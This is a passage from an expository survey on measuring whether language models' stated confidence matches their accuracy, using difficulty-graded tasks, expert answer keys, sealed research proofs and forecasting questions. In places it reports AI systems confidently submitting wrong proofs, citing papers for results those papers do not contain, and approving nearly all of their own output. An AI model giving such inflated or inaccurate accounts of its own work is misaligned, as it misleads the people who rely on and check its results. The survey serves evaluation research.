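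The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. A rating of 9 out of 10 is not necessarily a claim of 90%, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that each model's lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. If a model's ratings ranged from 4 to 10, a 7 became 0.5. The two subsets also contain different tasks, so the comparison mixes difficulty with task type. Some of the "standard" tasks were hard too. The models averaged 4% on the pronunciation of Japanese characters and 24% on finding checkmate in one move.

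Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked the models how much effort each task took, and converted low effort into a high estimate of success. This estimate was less overconfident on the Hard subset, with a gap of 0.257 for GPT and −0.060 for Claude. But its gap also rose between the subsets for all twelve models, so the estimate was still not stable.

A cleaner test changes the difficulty and keeps the task the same. In a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built a task called LifeEval. A model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then calculate the actual probability from US life tables. For a guess $k$, a radius $r$, a minimum age $a$ and sex $s$, it is

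$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s),$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Difficulty is one minus the probability that the best possible guess would achieve, so it doesn't depend on the tested model or on anyone's opinion.

On the hardest questions, with a radius of one year, the eleven models had an average confidence of 34.2% and an actual probability of 9.6%. On the easiest, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds too weakly to changes in difficulty. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82.4 points but confidence rose by only 46.3, about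 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. If a model's confidence responds this weakly but is right on average, the model will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The models behind this average differed widely. Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. Roughly, a coefficient of 1 means that confidence stayed the same as questions got harder, and a coefficient of 0 means that it fell as much as accuracy did. The coefficient was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.168 across the five reasoning models and 0.732 across the six chat models. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models' lower coefficients suggest that the effect may be smaller in newer systems.

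However, difficulty is unusually easy to recognize in LifeEval, because each question states the radius and one year is clearly a narrower target than twenty. Research problems rarely show their difficulty so plainly, and a subtle error can make a hard problem look easy. Michael and colleagues also note that the life tables may have been in the models' training data.

Training may not remove the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning for calibration was underconfident on MATH-500, a relatively easy mathematics benchmark, but overconfident by 23 to 52 points on three harder ones. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) instead makes a model artificially uncertain, for example by having it unlearn material, and trains a probe on the result to estimate confidence.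 The improvement in calibration on hard questions tended to be much larger than any loss on easy ones. This is a promising way to get examples of uncertainty from questions a model would otherwise find easy, but removing knowledge from a model may not reproduce its uncertainty about things nobody knows.

### A predictor that uses only difficulty

A model could pass an easy-to-hard test just by recognising which questions are hard, without being able to judge its own answers.

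Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question had a difficulty $d$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer was right with probability $1-d$. Their predictor gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence, $1-d$.

This predictor is calibrated by design, and its simulated ECE was 0.01. Its other scores follow from a short calculation. Write $p = 1-d$ for the confidence. The expected squared error of an answer with confidence $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so

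$$\text{Brier} = \int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.17.$$

Right answers come more often from easy questions, so their confidence has density $2p$, while that of wrong answers has density $2(1-p)$. The chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one is

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2p \left( \int_0^p 2(1-q)\,dq \right) dp = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

The simulation gave the same two figures. An AUROC of 0.83 would be a good result for a real model, but this predictor would assign equal confidence to a correct proof and an incorrect proof of the same theorem. If the researcher compares only right and wrong answers to the same question, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC falls to 0.5. An easy-to-hard test should therefore report discrimination within each difficulty level, and preferably within each question, as well as over the whole set.

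Xia and colleagues also propose a measure called sensitivity, which compares how much confidence differs between answers with different meanings with how much it differs between answers with the same meaning. The difficulty-only predictor scores zero on this measure. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of obtaining confidence on eleven models, and found that most methods did poorly at distinguishing answers with different meanings. Sensitivity requires no answer key, so an evaluator can measure it on the target questions themselves. But a high score doesn't show that the better answer gets the higher confidence, and a predictor that assigned confidence at random scored 0.18.

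Real confidence signals carry information about difficulty beyond whether the answer is right. Bao and colleagues reworded each problem in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. On the two collections, this disagreement had rank correlations of 0.557 and 0.532 with the share of other models that failed the problem. Among problems the tested model had answered correctly, the correlations were still 0.550 and 0.423. A model's answers can therefore be unstable on a hard problem even when its original answer is right. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem about complex numbers that 75% of the reference models failed, but on the seven rewordings it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice.

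Whether this matters depends on how people use the confidence. A predictor that only tracks difficulty would help someone choose which of 700 manuscripts to send to a referee first. It would add nothing for a reader deciding whether to believe one proof of a notoriously hard conjecture, who already knows the problem is hard.

### Extending the trend beyond the last label

The target questions are harder than any that have labels, so evaluators would like to extend the trend to them. Suppose a researcher has five difficulty levels with 100 labelled questions each, and a sixth level without labels.

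| Level | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 94% | −2 |
| 2 | 88% | 85% | 3 |
| 3 | 84% | 76% | 8 |
| 4 | 80% | 67% | 13 |
| 5 | 76% | 58% | 18 |
| 6 | 72% | unknown | unknown |

Accuracy falls by 9 points per level, so a straight line predicts 49% accuracy at level 6 and a gap of 23 points between confidence and accuracy. The researcher has to extrapolate only accuracy, because she can observe confidence.

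Even if the straight line is correct, sampling error gives the prediction a standard error of about 5 points at level 6 and 10 points at level 10. The line cannot continue for long, because by level 12 it predicts an accuracy below zero. A claim about level 6 is reasonable if the trend has been steady over several levels, the tasks are of the same kind, and the method has predicted known levels well. The researcher can check the last condition by fitting the line to levels 1 to 3 and predicting level 4, then fitting it to levels 1 to 4 and predicting level 5. If those predictions are off by 15 points, she shouldn't expect the next one to be more accurate.

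Research on training gives some reason to trust short steps more than long ones. Hase and colleagues asked how much a model improves on hard questions if it learns only from easy ones. They compared this improvement with the one from hard training examples:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. If a model scores 50% without examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, it has recovered 80% of the gap. Models usually recovered a surprisingly high 70% to 100%, although this share showed signs of falling when the difference in difficulty was large. Kordi and colleagues later used ten finer levels and found much weaker transfer. Transfer was best between neighbouring levels and declined with distance, and training on a distant level sometimes left a model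 less accurate than no training. Both studies measured accuracy, and a model can become more accurate on hard questions while remaining overconfident about them.

Extrapolation also requires placing the target questions on the difficulty scale. School grade doesn't extend to open problems, and nobody can calculate other models' pass rate without an answer key. For human solving time, we know only that it exceeds the time people have already spent. The evaluator has to rely on expert judgement or on signals such as disagreement between answers to reworded versions of a question, which are rough guides because they correlate with difficulty at about 0.5. If these signals come from the tested model, a hard question that it consistently gets wrong will be rated easy.

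The answer key may also be less accurate on the hardest questions. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people with or studying for a PhD make errors on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems. Suppose a model answers 80% of the hardest questions correctly and states 80% confidence, but the key is wrong on 10% of them. If the key's errors are unrelated to the model's, and the model's wrong answers never match the key's, its measured accuracy is 72%. The model then appears overconfident by 8 points, entirely because of errors in the key.

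Even with a perfect answer key, somebody could check the hardest labelled question. A question may have a label because it has a short numerical answer, because a computer can test the solution, or because specialists already know the method. These features can make a question easier for a model to answer or to judge, but they are not the same as difficulty. For example, factoring a large number can be extremely hard even though checking the factors is trivial. Verifying a long, routine argument can also take far more effort than producing it. A trend in calibration across difficulty levels is therefore weak evidence about calibration on questions that nobody can check.

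Researchers could test part of this by comparing questions of similar difficulty whose answers took experts very different amounts of time to verify. If the gap grew with checking time, extrapolating from difficulty alone would be too optimistic. If it did not, the evaluator would have more reason to trust the trend, though the comparison would still include only questions that experts had managed to check.

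## Expert-written questions with unpublished answers

Specialists who write hard questions can also supply the answer key. Evaluators who could not judge the answers themselves can then use the key to test every later model, as long as it is correct and the models have not seen it.

GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) shows how people build such a set. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were studying for a PhD in the subject. A second expert answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried the question, with free use of the web. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They were in nearly the same position as an evaluator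 who cannot judge a model's answer, except that an answer key existed.

The experts chose the answer in the key only 65% of the time, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts later recognised. In the remaining cases, either the expert or the question writer may have been wrong, so the key for questions this hard is somewhat uncertain.

Secrecy matters because leaked answers can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of its answers to 100 questions. Its training data included the answers to 50 of them, and it gets all of those right, along with 40 of the other 50. Its overall accuracy of 90% matches its confidence, but its accuracy on the questions that had not leaked is only 80%. Question sets differ in how well they guard against this. People can download GPQA's answers, and Rein and colleagues could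 only ask them not to post the questions online. Humanity's Last Exam, a larger set from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has both public and private questions.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, and its public version has 2,500 questions from about a thousand contributors. Contributors first tested each question on several leading models, and only questions the models answered incorrectly went on to expert reviewers.

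The test asks a model for its answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% in the same response. A second model then compares the answer with the key. The exam reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares each bin's gap before averaging:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} \left(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. The model in the first section was right on 72% of the answers it gave at 90% confidence and 60% of those it gave at 60% confidence. Its ECE was 0.09, and its RMS error is 0.127.

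In early results, GPT-4o answered about 3% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of around 90%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, answered 8% or 9% correctly, with an error above 80%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about 25% accuracy and an error of about 50%. These figures are now historical, but they show how to read such a score. If GPT-5 had stated 92% confidence in every answer, its higher accuracy alone would have reduced the error to 67%. The rest of the improvement must have come from changes in its confidence.

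The selection of questions also inflated the first figures. GPT-4o and o1 were among the models used to screen submissions, so questions were chosen partly because these models got them wrong, which causes the distortion described in the previous section. The effect is probably smaller for later models, which were not used in the screening.

### When the key is wrong

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted the answer keys for about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It noted that the exam's instructions did not require reviewers to verify a contributor's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers then had experts check the same group of questions, and estimated that about 18% were faulty.

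As the previous section showed, even a lower error rate in the answer key can make a calibrated model look overconfident. On the same assumptions, if 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time scores about 81%. An evaluator who trusted the key and lowered the model's confidence to 81% would make its calibration worse. If 18% of the key's answers were wrong, the same model would score about 74%, and a model that was always right would score only 82%.

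Wrong answer keys cannot explain the early results. Even if 18% of the keys were wrong and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, its accuracy would have been only about 21%. Errors in the key matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

Screening by models makes this worse because questions with wrong keys are likely to survive it. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the screening model can solve 70% of the questions. It fails 285 of the 950 sound questions, and these stay in the set. It also appears to fail nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, whether or not its answers are correct, so most of these stay too. The share of wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to about 15%, and reviewers have to find the errors afterwards. A later section shows how to correct for a known rate of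 grading errors.

### Sealed proofs and a withdrawn judgement

Short answers are easy to compare with an answer key, but much of research consists of arguments. First Proof, a series of tests organised by mathematicians, uses problems whose answers are proofs. The paper *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of ten questions that came up in the research of eleven mathematicians, each of whom contributed to the set. They had solved every question, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but had never put the solutions on the internet or presented them in talks. They posted the solutions in encrypted form and released the decryption key on 13 February 2026. The encryption kept the solutions from the models and prevented the mathematicians from changing them after seeing the models' output.

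A sealed proof is only a partial answer key, though. A model may prove the same theorem in another way, so a specialist still has to read its argument. Abouzaid and colleagues did not specify a grading scheme and said ten questions were too few for a benchmark. They let anyone try the problems and share the results.

OpenAI tried all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the attempts, including the one at problem 2, had "a high chance of being correct", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. By 20 February OpenAI had withdrawn that judgement on problem 2, because the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had persuaded it that the proof was wrong.

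How badly does this reflect on OpenAI's confidence? "A high chance" is not a number. If it meant 90% for each of the six proofs, and errors were independent, the probability of at least one wrong proof would be

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47.$$

One failure would then be unsurprising. If it meant 99%, the probability of a failure would be only about 6%, and the withdrawal would be some evidence of overconfidence.

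The judgement also depended on people. OpenAI based it on expert feedback, and its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy. For some problems, they picked the best of several attempts. Picking by hand probably raises the share of correct proofs, but it also favours wrong proofs that look convincing to the people picking. The episode therefore provides evidence about a group of people working with a model, but little about the probability the model would have given if asked.

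Models working alone also showed little caution. The Sociable reports that in the organisers' trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but two survived expert review.

### Thirty-nine proofs and a hundred referee reports

The second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was a proper benchmark. The organisers asked mathematicians for unpublished results with proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors had to register in advance what was new about the argument and how difficult they thought the problem was. They also promised not to work for AI companies during the project. Another expert refereed each human proof, and some were revised as a result.

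Contributors then tried their problems on several models, under agreements that the companies would not retain the data. Two problems were dropped because their answers followed too easily from existing literature. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set, so the set is again selected for model failure. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was tested later, is closely related to models used in the trial. The selection effect is probably milder than in Humanity's Last Exam because so few problems were dropped.

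The organisers ran all the tests themselves to rule out human help. The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic teams' harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times to plan, write and check a proof. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without further interaction. Together they produced 39 of the 40 possible proofs. The missing one was due to a technical fault, so no system declined a problem because it doubted its answer.

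Thirty specialists met at Harvard to judge the 39 proofs, which carried animal names to hide their origin. Two or three referees read each proof and recommended one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two counted as a pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces all 100 individual recommendations. The referees split between pass and fail on only one proof. They could ask each other for mathematical clarification, and they could all have missed an error, but verdicts this consistent are a much firmer basis for calibration than the answer keys FutureHouse examined.

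By these verdicts, 17 of the 39 proofs (44%) passed. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness on five each, and the Princeton harness on one. However, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven", and the organisers' later comparison with the third batch implies seven.

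The style of the proofs was a poor guide to which steps to doubt. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the proofs tended to be very detailed on routine steps and brief on the hardest ones, sometimes claiming that these followed from standard arguments. Some cited papers for results that the papers do not contain. A reader who judged a proof by its general care could easily be misled, and so could a model that grades its own work by reading the finished text.

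The second batch had no penalty for wrong proofs, so a system with a 5% chance of being right had every reason to submit. Submitting a proof therefore did not show that the system was confident in it, and the 44% does not measure overconfidence.

### Paying for silence

For the third batch, the organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one, according to First Proof (2026). Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a problem without a submission received 0.

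To see what this rewards, take the simple case in which a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system that believes its proof has a probability $p$ of being correct expects to score

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1.$$

The expected score is positive only if $p$ is greater than one half. To maximize it, a system should submit an answer at 60% confidence, where the expected score is 0.2, and abstain at 40%, where submitting would lose 0.2 on average.

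The real threshold is only about one half because referees could give intermediate scores. If correct proofs earn $g$ on average and wrong ones lose $l$, submitting pays when

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

With an average of 0.8 for correct proofs and −0.6 for wrong ones, the threshold is 43%. With 0.7 and −0.9, it is 56%.

The decision to submit shows only whether a system's confidence is above or below this threshold. Systems with 55% and 99% confidence both submit, so the test cannot detect a system whose confidence is 99% when it should be 55%. Even this inference assumes that the system was given the scoring rule and acted to maximise its score. A harness might instead decline to submit because it ran out of time, or because its designers set a stricter standard for its proofs.

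Organisers could learn more by varying the penalty. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one $-\lambda$, the threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to submit |
|---|---|
| 0 | any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A system that would submit a proof at a penalty of 3 but not at 9 has between 75% and 90% confidence in it. Asking for a stated probability with every proof would be even simpler, would add no work for the referees, and would let the organisers compute a Brier score.

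### What the third batch measured

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, each with one attempt per problem. The problems had known proofs of at most 12 pages. The organisers tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra directly. Siege is Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, and the new version of ProofCouncil combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. MerLean, from another academic team, is built on OpenAI models, and Humanize is built on the open-weight model Kimi K3.

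First Proof announced nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra and none for Humanize. The organisers' full report, whose scores Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reproduce, counts a submission as correct if its average score is at least 0.5. By that standard, MerLean solved four problems and Siege solved three. Only Siege declined any problems, leaving 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 unanswered.

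The table adds exact 95% binomial intervals for the share of submissions that are correct. The last column shows what the totals would be if every correct proof scored 1 and every other submission −1.

| System | Submitted | Correct | Share correct | 95% interval | Simplified total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% | 55% to 100% | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% | 35% to 93% | 4 |
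| Siege | 5 | 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% | 1 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% | −2 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 31% | −10 |

Humanize is the clearest failure of confidence. On the simplified scoring, it would have gained ten points by submitting nothing, so either its confidence was badly wrong or it did not base its submissions on that confidence. MerLean would also have scored higher by submitting nothing.

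Siege's decisions to decline are harder to assess. Three of its five submissions were correct, a smaller share than GPT-6 Astra achieved without declining anything. This does not show that Siege is less well calibrated, because the two systems run on different models and a weaker prover should decline more often if it is well calibrated. The five blanks do not show that Siege would have failed on those problems either, because nobody can grade a proof that it did not submit.

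The AUROC depends heavily on those missing proofs. If Siege would have failed all five problems, its decisions separated its correct and wrong answers quite well, with an AUROC of 0.86. If it would have solved three of the five, the AUROC is 0.5, because it would have been right as often on the problems it declined as on those it submitted. In that second case, submitting the three correct proofs and two wrong ones would also have added 1 point to its simplified total.

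Weak evidence suggests that the declined problems were harder. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems after the expert evaluation. According to its own model-based checker, Ansatz solved all but problems 4 and 9 within its time limit, and Siege had declined both. But five problems chosen at random from the ten would include both 22% of the time. ProofCouncil's nine successes also show that at least one existing system could solve most of the declined problems.

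Another experiment with Ansatz suggests that systems rarely decline to answer, whatever the penalty, because they approve nearly everything they write. On the second-batch problems, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues let the agents that wrote intermediate results also review them. The agents rejected only 3 of 831. When a separate reviewer agent reread 206 of the accepted results, it rejected 20, and the problem on stochastic partial differential equations no longer counted as solved. The true error rate is unknown because the 206 were not a random sample and the second reviewer was also a language model.

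Ten problems are also too few to measure calibration at any one confidence level. A system that is right 90% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time, so GPT-6 Astra's score alone cannot firmly rule out an accuracy of 90%. To estimate an accuracy near 70% to within 10 points, the organisers would need about 80 graded proofs from the same system at the same confidence level. That would take eight batches, and companies usually replace their models well before then. Pooling results from different systems on the same problems doesn't solve this, because the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same ones.

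Referees are in shorter supply than proofs. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36, according to First Proof, while thirty experts spent two days grading the batch. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that Abouzaid described "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding of the previous batch. Sets with short answers avoid this bottleneck and can contain hundreds of questions, but a model can get the right number from a faulty argument, and the test measures only its confidence in the number.

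### Problems with a short known proof

The ten questions in the first batch are not a random sample of research questions. In their paper, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues describe them as drawn from the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are working on, which is fair as a contrast with competition problems. But somebody had already solved each one, with a proof short enough for the page limit. Most were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger works whose main results the mathematicians considered out of reach for the models. The organisers also left out questions that the models could not restate properly, and they balanced the second batch across fields and levels of difficulty.

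Unpublished answers can also closely resemble published ones. Problem 2 of the second batch was similar to a problem whose solution its contributor had already published. Three systems solved Problem 2, all by adapting the earlier proof. High confidence is reasonable in such a case, but we can learn little from it about confidence on problems where no similar proof exists.

Success on solved problems can therefore make a system's decision to submit look more reliable than it would be on open ones. As the first section explained for confidence scores, the same ability to separate right answers from wrong ones gives less reliable results when right answers are rare. Suppose a harness submits only proofs that its internal checker approves, and the checker approves 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If 70% of the harness's proofs are correct, about 91% of its submissions will be correct.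 If only 5% of its proofs are correct, as might happen on open problems, about 19% of its submissions will be.

Longer proofs might bring the tests closer to the target questions. First Proof has raised its page limit from five to eight and then to 12, but any rise in overconfidence across its batches could not be attributed to length alone, because the systems, problems and scoring also changed, and only the third batch gave systems any reason to decline a problem. A fair comparison would give the same systems problems of all three lengths and require a probability for each. It would still cover only problems with known proofs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids that restriction by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures, but these have no sealed answers to check against.

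## Forecasting questions that resolve later

First Proof had to encrypt its solutions because a leak would have spoiled the test. Questions about the future don't need this protection. On 1 October, for example, nobody knows what share of the cars registered in Italy in November will be electric, so the answer cannot be in a model's training data, and no question writer can have recorded it wrongly. An evaluator cannot check the model's forecast at that point, just as she cannot check its answer to a target question. Once the November registration figures come out, anyone can score the forecast.

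The researcher first writes an exact question, such as whether battery-electric cars will make up at least 6.5% of car registrations. She also specifies the source of the figure, the deadline and what happens if the source publishes nothing. She then notes the model's knowledge cutoff, which is the date its training data end, and decides whether the model may search the web. Next, she records the model's probability. After the deadline, she enters 1 for yes or 0 for no in the answer key and calculates the Brier score and ECE.

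The recorded number is usually the probability of "yes", not the model's confidence in its own answer, so a forecast of 20% means 80% confidence in "no".

### Leaks and disputed outcomes

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so many researchers run backtests, which use questions about events that happened after the model's cutoff but before the test. If the model can search the web, it may find the outcome. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, limited their news search to articles published before each question was written, but the search engine still returned some later articles, which they had to remove.

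Even rare leaks can change the result of a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest in which a system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster (superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records). The system's developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of search results. If a leak reduces a question's Brier score to zero, leaks on 3% of the questions would explain the whole difference. If each question had ten search results and leaks were scattered at random, about 15% of the questions would have at least one leak.

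*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) avoided this by collecting evidence once, in late October 2025, for questions that would resolve by the end of December. The same evidence can be given to any later model, though a model trained after December may have the outcomes in its training data. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian et al., 2026) instead disguised past events by replacing names and shifting dates. Restoring the real names and dates raised the models' scores on probability questions by only one point out of 100, so recall seems to have helped little on those questions.

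Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and look up what happened. When an expert rechecked 100 of them, two had the wrong outcome and two more should have been annulled. Like wrong answers in an expert-written key, such errors can make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. It was hardest to establish that an obscure event had not happened, because such an event can happen without news coverage.

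### Many questions about one event

A researcher asks 100 questions about five elections, 20 on each, and the model gives every answer 70% confidence. If the polls in one country are badly wrong, many of the 20 answers about that election will fail together. Write $n$ for the number of questions, $m$ for the number per event, and $\rho$ for the correlation between the errors of two forecasts about the same event. The effective sample size is

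$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the 100 questions carry as much information as $100/6.7 \approx 15$ independent ones. The standard error of the accuracy rises from 4.6 points to about 12. A 15-point shortfall, with only 55% of the answers right, would be strong evidence of overconfidence if the questions were independent, but here it could easily be due to chance.

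SocietyBench has 25,364 questions that ask for a probability, but they concern only five events. Even if the within-event correlation $\rho$ is just 0.05, they provide about as much information as 100 independent questions, and more questions about the same five events would add very little.

### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on events. He sampled 300 questions that resolved within a 46-day period after 1 October 2025, which he took as the latest knowledge cutoff of the five models. To reduce overlap, he allowed at most two questions from any recurring series. The models received each question and its rules, and had to give a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes".

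| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Answered "yes" | Put "yes" at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.120 | 109 | 123 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | 0.298 | 81 | 222 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | 0.297 | 72 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.433 | 0.395 | 69 | 299 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | 0.284 | 96 | 257 |

About 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so forecasting 40% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude did better. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, on the grounds that GPT-5.2 used by far the most reasoning and had the highest ECE.

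The last two columns, taken from the paper's detailed results, cast doubt on the second conclusion. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" on 69 questions but gave "yes" a probability of at least 50% on 299. It probably reported confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes", so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Its ECE of 0.395 is the gap between its average forecast of 80% and the 40% of questions that resolved "yes". If the 80% was confidence in its own answers, it should be compared with the model's 65% accuracy, which reduces the average gap to 15 points. All the other models except Claude show the same mismatch, so their ECEs are probably inflated too.

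Overconfidence remains even without this error. Among answers given with more than 90% confidence, GPT-5.2 was wrong 28% of the time and Claude was wrong 21% of the time. But KalshiBench is poor evidence that reasoning harms calibration.

Karkar and Chopra tested whether calibration depends on the subject by giving four models 25 questions in each of six fields. GPT-5's ECE ranged from 0.09 in geopolitics to 0.26 in sports, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.12 in geopolitics to 0.33 in sports. Adding news lowered GPT-5's ECE in finance from 0.20 to 0.14 but raised it in technology from 0.23 to 0.30. In one case, the news led a model to mistake applications to MATS, an academic programme, for registrations at the Mid-America Trucking Show.

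These differences are hard to interpret with so few questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered 25 questions, five at each probability of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, would have an average ECE of 0.17 by chance alone. The study may also have the same scoring error as KalshiBench. GPT-4.1 got 22 of 25 geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given each of its answers a probability of at least 50%, its score could not have exceeded 0.34.

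### Good calibration from base rates

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. To tell such a forecaster from a skilled one, Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score as described in the first section. They call resolution "refinement", and higher is better. The last row of the table adds a forecaster who gives every question a probability of 29.2%, the share that resolved "yes".

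| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration penalty | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| Always 29.2% | 0.207 | 0 | 0 |

The constant forecast, which gives every question the overall share that resolved "yes", has perfect calibration and the worst Brier score. Nobody knew that share exactly in advance, but a forecaster could have guessed it fairly well, since about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, resolve "yes". All the models overestimated how often events happen, with average forecasts between 37% and 42%. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no", so a forecaster who knew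 this could predict them well with little insight into any particular plan.

Training can improve calibration on such questions, and the choice of reward matters. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper, but SocietyBench's "calibration score" is not, because it uses the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% scores 58 out of 100 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 70.

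Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one open model on 7,076 resolved news questions, using a different proper scoring rule as the reward for each copy. Each copy made eight forecasts per question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. On 965 other questions, the untrained model had an ECE of 0.110. Training with the logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes confident errors, lowered it to 0.043. The Brier rule gave 0.057, and a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% gave 0.095. The models trained with the logarithmic and Brier rules had almost the same Brier score, 0.165, so comparing Brier scores alone would not have revealed their difference in calibration. Most of the rules had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

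It is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to other kinds of questions. "Yes" outcomes made up 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one. Part of what they learned may be that most events in news questions do not happen.

### Language models against human forecasters

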